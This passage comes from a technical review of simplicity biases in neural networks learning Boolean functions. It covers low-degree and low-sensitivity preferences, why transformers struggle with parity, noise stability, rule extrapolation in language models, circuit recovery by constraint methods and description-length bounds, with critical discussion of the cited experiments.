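This polynomial has degree 4, yet it equals the smaller of x1 and x2 on all nine combinations of their values. If the inputs are only −1 and +1, taking the smaller is the same as OR. So the transformer's completion is complex as a polynomial but has a very short description, and it agrees with the Boolean result wherever both apply.

The learning rate was higher than in the original Boolean experiments. With the lower rate from those experiments, the coefficients hadn't settled after six million steps, but the product x1x2 seemed likely to keep a large coefficient. Abbe and colleagues also stopped training once the error was low. Pushkin and colleagues trained for longer, and they leave open whether early stopping strengthens the bias. On another task, where the target was always 1 and one input was frozen at 1, their transformer did learn the minimum-degree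 solution.

Random-feature models can fail even on that constant target. If the other inputs take at least three values and each hidden unit computes (1 + weighted sum)², the learned function approaches (2x1 + 3)/5 instead of 1 as the number of inputs grows. The Boolean proof relies on the coefficients of different products in a random hidden unit being uncorrelated. This doesn't hold for general inputs, so the penalty on a function isn't simply a sum of separate penalties for each product.

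Pushkin and colleagues prove that the rule still holds in two cases. One is a random-feature model with suitable polynomial units, a fixed number of real-valued inputs and random weights that shrink towards zero. The other represents each input value as a root of unity, one of several complex numbers evenly spaced around a circle. When an input can take only two values, the roots of unity are +1 and −1, so this case extends the Boolean one.

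### When low degree recovers the process behind the data

The previous examples measure degree in the bits the network receives. These bits may be a scrambled version of simpler hidden variables, much as pixels depend on the objects in a scene. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, ask whether a learner with a low-degree bias would recover those variables. They assume that an invertible function turns hidden bits z into observed bits x. The learner can compute the answer directly from x, or first compute an internal representation and then compute the answer from it. It picks the solution with the lowest total degree, summed over its steps.

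For a single task, the direct solution never has a higher total degree than the two-step solution, so the bias does not favor recovering z. With many tasks, the representation's degree counts only once, so the two-step solution has the lower total degree if the representation simplifies enough of the tasks.

The best representation then depends on how likely each task is. If all tasks are equally likely, every representation that keeps the necessary information does equally well on average. If functions of low degree in z are more likely, the best representation recovers the hidden bits exactly, apart from their order and possible negations. This is the no-free-lunch argument applied to representations, and the bias helps only if the tasks are simple in terms of the hidden variables.

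Recovering z can also change the answers in a missing region. Zhang and colleagues consider training inputs in which at most r of the hidden bits are true, and a new task that is a parity of the hidden bits. If the recovered variables lower the task's degree enough, the two-step solution is correct on every possible input, whereas every minimum-degree direct solution has a mean squared error above 1.

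The theorems describe an ideal learner that minimises total degree over an unlimited number of tasks. They don't show that gradient descent does this, and the main result requires some tasks whose answer is a single hidden bit. The result can also fail if the architecture favours functions other than those of low degree. The learner may then recover a complicated mixture of the hidden bits, even when the tasks are simple.

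## Transformers and functions that react to single bits

The transformers in the missing-region experiments usually replaced long products of bits with shorter ones. The way a transformer reads its input may partly explain this. It turns each bit into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that marks the bit's position. In each attention step, each position assigns a score to every position in the string. Softmax turns its scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of all the vectors. A small fully connected network then processes each position separately. After several such layers, the transformer reads its answer from a single position.

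If all the attention scores are equal and the input has 100 bits, each bit has a weight of 1/100, so flipping one bit barely changes the average. Attention can favour a single position, but the lead in score this requires grows with the input. To give x1 half of the total weight in an n-bit input, its score must exceed the others by ln(n − 1), which is 4.6 for 100 bits and 9.2 for 10,000. If the lead stays at 4.6, x1 gets only about 1% of the weight in a 10,000-bit input.

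Parity depends on every bit, so favouring a few positions doesn't help. Averaging all positions equally gives the fraction of 1s, but the rest of the network must turn that fraction into an answer that switches n times as the number of 1s goes from 0 to n, compared with only once for majority.

### Transformers compared with recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read the bits one at a time and update an internal state. To compute parity, they only have to switch that state whenever a 1 arrives, which they learn to do easily. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares transformers with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. Its measure, average sensitivity divided by the number of bits, is the same as Franco's C1.

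The first experiments measured the functions that networks computed with random weights, mostly on 20-bit strings. When the weights were drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, a range few people would start training with, the transformers' functions mostly had very low sensitivity. The LSTMs' functions were more sensitive, though still less so than uniformly random functions. With the smaller starting weights that engineers use in practice, both kinds of network had low sensitivity and the difference between them shrank.

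A second experiment tested more directly how networks fill in missing rows. The researchers took 1,000 random 40-bit strings and chose each label by a coin toss. These labels follow no rule, and nearly all of the 2^40 rows are missing, so a trained network's behaviour on the missing rows reflects its own bias. Both kinds of network reached zero training error. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but it ended much lower in the transformers.

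On functions of few variables, transformers predicted new strings almost perfectly even when 10% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted the wrong labels too and did badly on new strings. Even with correct labels, LSTMs were worse than transformers at learning parities of a few bits hidden among many irrelevant ones, although they are better at full parity. A preference for low sensitivity in transformers would fit this pattern, but so would a preference for low degree, and these functions don't distinguish between the two.

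### Why solutions for parity are fragile

Earlier theory gave two conflicting accounts of what transformers can learn. In a transformer without layer normalisation, flipping one input bit changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by the input length n. This limit explains why parity is hard, but it wrongly implies that "copy x1" is hard too. Layer normalisation removes the limit, and Chiang and Cholak used it in 2022 to construct a transformer that computes parity, but they found that gradient descent couldn't reach such a solution in practice.

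Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the entries are almost equal, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies small differences, such as the trace of a single flipped bit. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that a transformer needs either large weights or strong magnification to compute a sensitive function. Apart from a small correction,

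C × average of (magnification)² ≥ average sensitivity / √(n log n)

where C depends on the size of the weights, and the magnification combines the largest factors from all layers. For parity the right-hand side grows roughly as √n, so with fixed weights the magnification must increase without limit. For majority and "copy x1" the right-hand side doesn't grow. The scores in the first attention layer don't count towards C, so the transformer can raise its score for x1 on longer inputs without affecting the bound.

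Strong magnification requires vectors with nearly equal entries, and a small random change to the weights usually destroys that balance. Hahn and Rofin move all the weights a short distance ρ in a random direction and average the squared change in the output over all inputs. If the outputs are +1 and −1, and the vectors have more than 12 entries per layer of the network, this change is eventually at least about

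average sensitivity / n

as the inputs get longer, however small ρ is. For parity the bound is close to 1, which is the change that would result if every output dropped to 0. For majority and "copy x1" it tends to 0 and so rules nothing out.

Weights that compute parity on long inputs are therefore at a sharp minimum, where the error is low but rises steeply in almost every direction. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on longer and longer inputs, the error around the solution became steeper for parity but not noticeably for majority. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) traces the steepness to the fully connected part of the network, which has to approximate a function that changes value each time the number of 1s increases by one.

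The theorem shows that parity solutions are fragile, but not that gradient descent must miss them. Hahn and Rofin argue for the second claim from the shape of the error surface and from failures other researchers have observed. The fragility disappears when the transformer has a scratchpad for intermediate results, because it can then compute the parity one bit at a time, much as a recurrent network does.

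### Inputs that no single flip affects

Kövér and colleagues replace the average with the full sensitivity profile, which is the number of inputs at each level of sensitivity. They also require the output to be at least ξ for a 1 and at most −ξ for a 0, for some fixed ξ above 0.

The first result covers the usual form of layer normalisation, which adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. This limits the magnification, so flipping one bit changes the final output by at most a constant divided by n. On long enough inputs, that change is too small to move the output from −ξ to ξ, so any fixed setting of the weights fails on every non-constant function.

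The main theorem sets ε to 0, which removes the ceiling. Take a transformer with L layers and vectors of D entries, and draw its weights uniformly from a bounded region. With probability 1, for all sufficiently large n, the number of inputs with sensitivity 0 is at least

n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

The proof begins with a single input. Strong magnification requires all D entries of some vector to be nearly equal. Each layer adds random constants to these entries, so the probability that their standard deviation is below η shrinks as η^(D−1). Summing this probability over all positions and layers shows that extreme magnification is very unlikely. With high probability, therefore, flipping a bit changes the output by an amount that tends to 0 as n grows, and once that change is below 2ξ, no single flip can alter the answer. The probability of an exception falls fast enough with n that the argument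 covers many inputs at once and exceptions stop beyond some length.

It follows that a function with fewer insensitive inputs than this has measure zero. The weight settings that compute it at every length have no volume, just as a line has no area. Here are four functions of n bits:

| Function | Average sensitivity | Inputs with sensitivity 0 | Ruled out for long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| parity | n | none | yes |
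| copy x1 | 1 | none | yes |
| x1 AND x2 | 1 | a quarter | no |
| majority | about 0.8 × √n | most | no |

"Copy x1" and "x1 AND x2" have the same average sensitivity, but only "copy x1" fails the test. Flipping x1 always changes the output of "copy x1", whereas no single flip changes the output of "x1 AND x2" when both bits are 0. Passing the test doesn't make a function easy to learn. Kövér and colleagues don't know whether having many insensitive inputs is enough, and they only conjecture that the set of weights computing majority has positive volume.

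They also check that the result doesn't merely reflect how many Boolean functions have inputs of sensitivity 0. A function chosen uniformly at random has one such input on average, and has at least one with a probability of about 63%. A random transformer is certain to have many once the inputs are long enough.

### "Copy x1" in theory and in practice

Kövér and colleagues then trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. Every transformer trained on "copy x1" or majority learned its function perfectly, but those trained on parity failed. Parities and majorities of 5 to 50 of the 100 bits gave patterns similar to those of full parity and full majority, respectively.

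Transformers easily learn "copy x1", even though the theory rules it out. Kövér and colleagues explain that their theorem is asymptotic, and that its effects may begin only at lengths longer than people use. The weights that compute "copy x1" at every length have zero volume, but the weights that compute it on 100 bits can still fill a sizeable region.

With two layers and vectors of 128 entries, a size within the tested range, the formula gives n^26.75 insensitive inputs. This exceeds the total number of inputs for every input length n from 2 to 205 bits, so the guarantee can't start before 206 bits.

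The random transformers in the experiments also had a small positive ε. Under that condition the first result applies, and it rules out majority on long inputs as well as "copy x1". The training results therefore don't show the theoretical contrast between the two functions. The failure on parity does match the theory, but it could already be predicted from average sensitivity. The experiments do support a strong general bias toward low sensitivity. Under all four ways of drawing random weights, the transformers had a sensitivity of 0 or close to it on the vast majority of 100-bit inputs.

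### Noise stability as an alternative

Haris and colleagues propose a different replacement for average sensitivity: noise stability, which measures how stable an output is when many bits are randomly flipped at once. They think it should be more informative about how much of a function's weight lies on short products.

Long products can affect average sensitivity much more than noise stability. Suppose a function has 1% of its weight on a product of 256 variables and the rest on the constant term. The product adds 2.56 to the average sensitivity but lowers the noise stability by at most 0.01. The average sensitivity then guarantees only that products of 15 or more variables hold at most 17% of the weight, while noise stability with δ = 0.1 lowers this limit to about 1%. For "copy x1", average sensitivity gives the tighter limit, 7% compared with 21% from noise stability.

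Haris and colleagues calculated such limits for four language models with inputs of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The limits from noise stability were two to ten times lower, so noise stability was the more informative measure for those models.

Their other argument is less convincing. Friedgut's theorem would allow up to 1,024 tokens that each have at least a tenth of the total influence, but they observed only five to ten. The influences add up to the total, so no model could have more than ten such tokens, and the observation is therefore not evidence against average sensitivity.

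They also used noise stability in training, by rewarding a transformer for giving similar outputs on an input and a noisy copy of it. The transformer then learned addition modulo 113 in about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500, and learned parities of two or three bits from partly wrong labels about 35% faster. Whether noise stability predicts how a transformer completes a partly seen function remains untested, because the experiments don't compare functions that fit the same training rows but rank differently on the two measures.

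### When the input bits are noisy

The bias towards insensitive functions can lead a network to learn the wrong rule. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) calculate each label from a clean string and then flip each bit of the string with probability p. They train the network on the noisy strings with the original labels and test whether it has learned the rule for clean strings.

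Noise of this kind can make a different rule the best predictor. For the AND of three bits with p = 0.25, a noisy string of 111 came from a clean 111 with probability 0.75³, or 42%, so the better guess is 0. "Always 0" is right on 87.5% of noisy examples, while AND is right on 85.5%. More data of the same kind would only strengthen the evidence for "always 0".

Parity and majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because each is its own best predictor at any noise level below one half. For majorities of three or five bits out of 20 to 50, at modest noise levels, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs and came close to the highest possible accuracy. On parity of four bits out of 20, many runs of both architectures failed, but transformers succeeded more often than LSTMs.

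Studies of Boolean learning often use these two functions, so Peters and colleagues also tested 3,200 random functions, each depending on a few of ten bits. The noise level ranged from 0 to 0.3, and each transformer had 5,000 training examples. The best predictor for noisy strings was never more sensitive than the target function. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, with little overfitting. They learned the target function only when that predictor was nearly identical to it.

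These failures don't by themselves show a simplicity bias. Any learner that minimises its error on noisy strings will move away from the target when another rule predicts better. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in sensitivity and error tend to grow together. The effect also requires a lot of noise, since at flip rates below about 10% the target was usually still the best predictor.

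To separate the two causes, they looked for a target that predicts almost as well as a simpler rule. They chose a function of eight bits that outputs 1 when exactly three or four of them are 1s, added six irrelevant bits, and set p to 0.2. The best noisy predictor outputs 1 when two, three or four of the eight bits are 1s. Its average sensitivity is about 2.6, compared with 3.5 for the target, but it is only 0.4 percentage points more accurate on noisy strings. The two rules disagree only on strings with two 1s among the eight bits, which make up about 1,100 of the 10,000 training examples, and the simpler rule is right on about 52% of those.

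The transformers still moved towards the simpler rule, even with the data so evenly balanced. The LSTMs also failed, but by memorising the training examples. Peters and colleagues then added a term, −λ × average sensitivity, to the quantity that training minimises. This term rewards high sensitivity, although the abstract describes it as a penalty. With the term added, transformers learned the true rule for a narrow range of λ.

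This is good evidence that low sensitivity decided the outcome, although it comes from one specially chosen function. The same term didn't help with a majority of four bits among 30 at p = 0.32. In that case, the best noisy predictor is far more accurate than the target, so a preference for sensitive functions can't offset the difference in accuracy.

### Prompts that break one of two rules

A similar choice between rules arises when a language model gets a prompt outside its training data. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained small models on strings that always obey two rules. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. The prompt "bbaab" breaks the second rule, but a model can still satisfy the first by adding one a.

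The training strings never show what should follow such a prompt, so the continuation depends on the model's bias, just as the model's outputs do for a missing region of a truth table.

The table shows how often the models kept the rule that was still possible. Mamba is a newer design that processes text in sequence without attention, and the last column is for a model that picks tokens at random:

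| Rule still possible | Rule the prompt breaks | Transformer | LSTM | Mamba | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even number of a's | starts with b | 45% | 86% | 59% | 50% |
| even number of a's | b's before a's | 7% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| equal numbers of a's and b's | a's before b's | 66% | 38% | 30% | 15% |
| equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | alphabetical order | 19% | 7% | 10% | 0.3% |
| square brackets paired and nested | parentheses paired and nested | 98% | 54% | 64% | 13% |
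| square brackets paired | parentheses paired | 98% | 100% | 68% | 13% |

The transformer did worst where the rule requires the parity of the number of a's, which Mészáros and colleagues suggest is because of its known difficulty with parity. It did better than the other models at checking for equal numbers of a's and b's, a less sensitive task whose average sensitivity grows only as √n, like that of majority.

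The two parity results, however, are weak evidence about extrapolation, because the transformer hadn't reliably learned the parity rule. Even on prompts that broke no rule, it produced an even number of a's only 39% and 16% of the time. Its results also varied widely across the five training runs.

Mészáros and colleagues propose that an ideal model would weight each explanation of its training data by 2^−K, where K is the explanation's Kolmogorov complexity, and use those weights to continue a broken prompt. Since no algorithm can compute K, they looked for signs of a similar preference during training. On the language with equal numbers of a's and b's, the transformer first raised the probability of all strings with the a's before the b's, and only later narrowed these down to the strings with equal numbers. They argue that the ordering rule is simpler, but they didn't measure the complexity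 of either rule.

After broken prompts, the transformer always kept the a's before the b's in the part it added, but it made the numbers of a's and b's equal in only 66% of cases. The ordering test is much easier to pass, so this gap may not reflect a preference for the simpler rule. A linear model scored 100% on the ordering test by stopping immediately, since an empty continuation contains nothing out of order.

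## Whether training finds the simplest rule, compared with explicit search

A network can favour simple rules without choosing the simplest rule that fits. Suppose a learner sees 64 of the 128 rows of a seven-bit table, which leaves 2^64 possible completions. If it always chose one of the billion simplest, it would rule out all but one in 18 billion completions, which is a very strong bias. But if it had no preference among those billion, it would have a one in a billion chance of choosing the simplest. The seven-bit experiments count against the claim that networks choose the simplest rule, because networks trained on the same 64 rows learned many different functions of varying complexity. The best evidence for that claim so far is the clause network, which came close to the shortest-formula oracle on short parities.

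A direct test needs a simple rule that fits the training data and a method that can find it. If ordinary training ends at a more complicated rule, the claim that training finds the simplest rule fails for that task. High accuracy alone doesn't show that a network found the rule. Tavares, Avelar and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on formulas that encode graph-colouring and clique problems. Average accuracy on held-out examples was close to 100%, but in one group of formulas the networks learned only 26% without error.

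### Recovering a hidden circuit

In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) tested whether a learner could reproduce the behaviour of two hidden random circuits. Each circuit turns 32 input bits into 32 output bits through five layers of 32 gates. About half the gates copy one value from the layer below. The rest are ANDs and ORs of two values in one circuit, and majorities of three values in the other. Each connection also has a 50% chance of negating its value. The learner sees the outputs for between 128 and 512 of the more than four billion possible inputs.

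Their own method trains a network of sign units under two conditions. For a unit with m inputs, the squared weights must add up to m, and the weighted sum must be at least √(m/3) away from zero on every training example. If the unit encounters every combination of the inputs that affect its output, each of those inputs must have a weight of at least √(m/3) in magnitude. Each of their squared weights is then at least m/3, so at most three inputs can affect the output. Such a unit can copy a value, take a majority of three, or compute an AND or OR by using a constant as its third input.

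To meet these conditions without gradient descent, Elser and Lal give every training example its own copy of the network, and every unit its own copies of its inputs, output and weights. One operation makes the smallest change that meets each unit's conditions separately. A second makes the smallest change that makes the copies agree, so that each output equals the inputs it feeds and all examples share the same weights. The algorithm repeatedly shifts the current values by a fraction of the difference between the two results. When the difference reaches zero, a single network satisfies every condition on every example.

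With 128 examples, this method stayed well below 100% accuracy on new inputs. With 256 or more, it approached 100% for both circuits within a million steps. Elser and Lal also trained ReLU networks with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Their accuracy did not jump in this way and showed no sign of reaching 100%, even with 512 examples. On the majority circuit with 256 examples, the networks typically fitted all the training data but got only 74% of the output bits right on new inputs. They got all 32 bits right on fewer than 0.25% of new inputs. Training on small batches made almost no difference.

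### How few examples could be enough

Elser and Lal estimate the smallest sufficient training set by comparing the information needed to specify a circuit with the information in each example. Each unit has 33 possible inputs, including the constant. It can copy or negate one of them in 2 × 33 ways or combine three in 8 × 5,456 ways, which gives 43,714 options. Specifying one option takes 15.4 bits, so specifying 160 units takes about 2,467 bits.

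Many of these circuits compute the same function. Reordering the gates within a hidden layer does not change the function, and neither does negating a gate's output if the gates that take it as input compensate. Removing this duplication saves 599 bits and leaves 1,868.

Each example gives fewer than 32 bits of information, because some output bits are constant or depend on others. From 100,000 random inputs, Elser and Lal estimated 10.6 bits per example for the AND/OR circuit and 14.2 for the majority circuit. Dividing 1,868 by these figures gives 176 and 132 examples. The observed jump between 128 and 256 examples fits both estimates but doesn't locate the limit precisely. The calculation assumes that wrong circuits often disagree with the right one. A circuit that differs only in a gate that rarely affects the output could match many more examples before one ruled it out.

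Once the number of examples is well above the limit, almost every circuit of the permitted kind that fits them behaves like the hidden circuit. The method therefore needs no preference for the simplest circuit. It benefits from a restriction bias, because Elser and Lal gave it the right number of layers, width and maximum number of inputs per gate. They acknowledge that good generalisation depends heavily on this choice.

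A similar count shows that the ReLU networks trained by gradient descent did not learn the simplest rule that fits the data, as measured by the length of a circuit description. Suppose a rule gets the whole output string right on 0.25% of inputs. The probability that it fits 256 random examples is 0.0025^256, or about 2^−2213. Fewer than 2^(s+1) rules have descriptions of at most s bits, so it is very unlikely that any rule this inaccurate fits the examples and has a description shorter than about 2,200 bits. The hidden circuit also fits the examples, and its description takes only about 1,868 bits.

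Several changes to the gradient-trained networks did not close the gap with the constraint method. Making the hidden units output only +1 or −1 raised accuracy on the majority circuit to 85% of output bits with 512 examples. Restricting the weights to two values of equal magnitude gave at most 71%, because those networks couldn't fit the training data. Keeping only each unit's three largest weights after every gradient step also worked poorly. That version has much the same three-input limit as the constraint method, so its poor result suggests that the search method matters as well as the set of permitted networks.

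The constraint method doesn't reliably find the smallest circuit either. Given the complete multiplication table for two-bit numbers, it found a circuit of nine gates. An exhaustive search found one with eight and proved that seven are not enough.

### Tasks on which gradient descent succeeds

Gradient descent did much better on a task where each output depends on few inputs. Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a rule that updates a row of cells step by step. Here 16 cells form a ring, and the new value of each is

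left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour)

The network receives all 16 cells and must predict the next 16. Elser and Lal added two penalties to gradient descent, one that favours small weights and one that keeps each unit's total squared weight near a fixed value. Together, the penalties push each unit towards a few large weights. The main text reports 100% accuracy on new inputs with 96 and 128 training examples, but the supplement gives about 99% for those sizes and 100% for 160. The constraint method also needed about 96 training examples.

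The penalised network first fitted all the training examples without finding the rule. Its training accuracy then stayed perfect for a long time while the penalties fell, before its accuracy on new inputs rose abruptly. If training had stopped at the first perfect fit, as it did in many of the seven-bit experiments, the network would not have found the rule.

The same penalties didn't work on the random circuits, or when the network had to predict two steps of Rule 30 at once, which makes each output depend on five inputs. In the two-step task, the penalised network had trouble fitting even its training data. A simple rule exists in all three tasks, but a penalty on individual weights seems to help gradient descent only when the rule is local and shallow.

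Starting weights can also determine the outcome. In *Machine-learnable Sets*, Elser and Lal (2026) trained networks to reproduce 8 × 8 black-and-white patterns after passing them through a layer of 36 units. The right half of each pattern mirrors the left, sometimes with black and white swapped, so a pattern contains only 33 bits of information. The network receives the pixels as a plain string, so it has to learn which ones are paired.

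They estimate that specifying the network takes 3,645 bits and that each example supplies about 30, so the minimum is about 120 examples. The constraint method learned the patterns with 300 or more examples. With 200, it was progressing in the same way when it ran out of time, but with 100 it behaved clearly differently.

The estimate is probably too low, because mirrored pixels always agree or always disagree within a pattern. Units that take them as inputs never receive every combination of values, so the proof of the three-input limit doesn't apply. In the solution Elser and Lal examined, units in the first part of the network each take four pixels as inputs. The researchers had not expected this design and don't know why the method produces it.

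For comparison, they trained tanh networks by gradient descent on 500 examples, with a penalty that kept the weights near a chosen size. Between 25% and 60% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the settings, while the constraint method succeeded every time. They counted a gradient-trained network as successful if it reproduced 99% of the training bits, so these rates measure fitting rather than generalisation. Every attempt used the same architecture, so the failures come from the starting weights and the path gradient descent took from them.

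### Penalising description length

Ordinary training minimises error, sometimes with a penalty on the weights. Even a perfect search for the minimum of that objective might not return the simplest network. The minimum description length principle changes the objective to

bits needed to describe the network + bits needed to describe the data with the network's help

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether optimising this objective keeps a correct network when it starts from one. For each artificial language, such as strings of several a's followed by the same number of b's, they had a small recurrent network that already gave the correct probabilities for the next symbol. They wrote each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 has a short description and 1117/50,000 has a long one, even though 1117/50,000 is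 the smaller number.

A genetic algorithm then mutated a population of networks that included the correct one, and kept those with better scores. The alternatives to description length were L1, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, and L2, which penalises their squares. The table gives the length of the final network in bits and, in brackets, how far its test loss was above the best possible:

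| Language | Correct network | Description length | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then equally many b's | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) |
| one type of bracket | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) |
| two types of bracket | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) |
| a fragment of English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) |

With L1 and L2, the search moved away from the correct network towards longer ones that fitted the training strings better and new strings worse. With description length, it kept the correct network or shortened it. In the last two languages, shortening made the network less accurate. With two types of bracket, the new network was slightly wrong but scored better on the objective, because its description was 252 bits shorter and its training loss only 9 bits higher. When Abudy and colleagues fixed the architecture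 and let only the weights change, the network for this language shrank to 490 bits and stayed accurate.

They couldn't combine description length with gradient descent, because the length of a weight written as a fraction doesn't change smoothly as the weight changes. They did run gradient descent with the other objectives on three languages, starting from the correct network. Test loss ended 0.1% to 1.0% above the optimum without a penalty, and 0.3% to 5.0% above it with L1 or L2. They tried only one penalty strength, and the drift without a penalty was very small. Because these experiments start from the correct network, they test whether training stays there, not whether it would find it.

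In the clause network, where weight decay led to shorter formulas, weight decay counted literals, so it was itself a penalty on description length. L1 and L2 penalize the size of a real-valued weight but not its number of digits, and a small weight can still have many digits. This difference may explain why the result here seems to conflict with the one from the clause network.

### Why a short enough network is sufficient

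Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove that the network with the shortest description generalises when a short program generated the data. Their programs can use loops, simple if-statements, addition and comparisons. They convert any such program into a ReLU network whose very repetitive weights compress well. For a program with L statements and V variables whose values never exceed B, the network's description length is at most of order L³V² ln B.

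The shortest network that fits the data can't be longer than this one, since this one fits too. There are only about 2^s networks with descriptions of up to s bits, so the counting argument used for guess and check works here too. With n examples, the expected error of the shortest fitting network is therefore at most of order

L³V² ln B / n

One of their examples is a program that checks whether a number up to N is prime by multiplying pairs of smaller numbers. With n training examples, the bound on the error is of order (ln N)/n. Always answering "not prime" is wrong on only about 1 in ln N numbers, so the bound is informative only if n is well above (ln N)². For N = 1,000,000, this threshold is about 190 training examples times an unknown constant.

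The theorem assumes that we already have the shortest network and doesn't address whether SGD would find it. But the counting argument in its proof applies to every fitting network with a description of at most s bits. Training could therefore miss the simplest rule on every run and still generalise well, as long as the rules it finds are short compared with the number of examples. The ReLU networks in the circuit experiment didn't meet this weaker requirement either.

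### Searching for a rule with few variables

Ghoukasian and Kratsios offer a guarantee for a ReLU network built from part of a truth table. Gradient descent plays no part in their method. It builds a logical rule in stages:

1. Find pairs of training rows that differ in one bit, and use them to estimate how strongly each bit affects the current rule's errors.
2. Select up to K bits with the largest estimated influence.
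3. Group the training rows by their values on those bits, and take a majority vote on whether the current rule is wrong in each group.
4. Use Espresso, a standard program for simplifying logic, to find a short OR of ANDs that agrees with the votes.
5. Combine this correction with the current rule by XOR, and repeat on the remaining errors.

A final step converts the rule into a ReLU network that gives the same output on every input.

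The guarantee covers a version that uses fresh random rows at each of up to m stages. It assumes that the influence estimates are accurate, that a clear gap separates the selected bits from the others, and that the errors at each stage depend only on the selected bits, of which there are at most S. With B input bits and T training rows, the error over the whole table is then, with high probability, at most

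C × √( m × (2^S + S ln(eB/S) + ln(m/δ)) / T )

where C is an unspecified constant and δ is part of the allowed failure probability. The important feature is that the number of rows needed grows with 2^S instead of 2^B. For S = 8, B = 15, one stage and δ = 0.1, the square root is still 0.52 with 1,000 rows. Unless C is well below 1, that is no better than guessing, so the experiments have to show whether the method works at this size.

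In those experiments, each target depends on a few randomly chosen bits and is otherwise a random function of them. Ghoukasian and Kratsios compared the method with a single run of Espresso on all the bits and with ReLU networks trained by Adam. These are the accuracies over the full table for targets that depend on eight of 15 bits:

| Training rows | Largest number of bits per stage (K) | Staged method | Espresso on all bits | Trained ReLU network |
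|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 69.1% | 65.1% | 62.5% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 83.9% | 72.7% |
| 4,000 | 6 | 83.8% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary training recovered the target completely from 4,000 rows, about an eighth of the table, but fell far short with 1,000. Those 1,000 rows contained enough information, since specifying such a target takes about 269 bits (256 for its outputs and 13 to name the eight relevant inputs) and each row supplies up to one bit. Whether ordinary training succeeds therefore depends on the number of examples, and it needs more of them than a search limited to the right kind of rule.

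The staged method has an advantage in the middle row because K equals the number of relevant bits. Once it selects the right eight bits, 1,000 rows cover about 98% of their 256 combinations, so it has to guess only about 2%. With K = 6 it can't examine all eight bits together, and even 4,000 rows didn't make up for that.

The staged method also fails when the training rows are too sparse to contain enough neighbouring pairs. A sample of 4,000 rows from a 23-bit table contains on average only about one pair for each bit. On that sample, the staged method reached 61% accuracy, compared with 93% for the trained network and 100% for Espresso run on all bits.

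The middle row of the table also shows that "simplest" can mean two different things, a short formula or few variables. Espresso looks for a short formula, although it doesn't guarantee the shortest. With 1,000 rows and all 15 bits available, it found formulas that fitted the training data but were wrong on 16% of the truth table. The target is a random function of only eight of the bits, so it has no especially short formula. A more thorough search for short formulas might therefore not recover it, but a search for rules with few variables recovered it.
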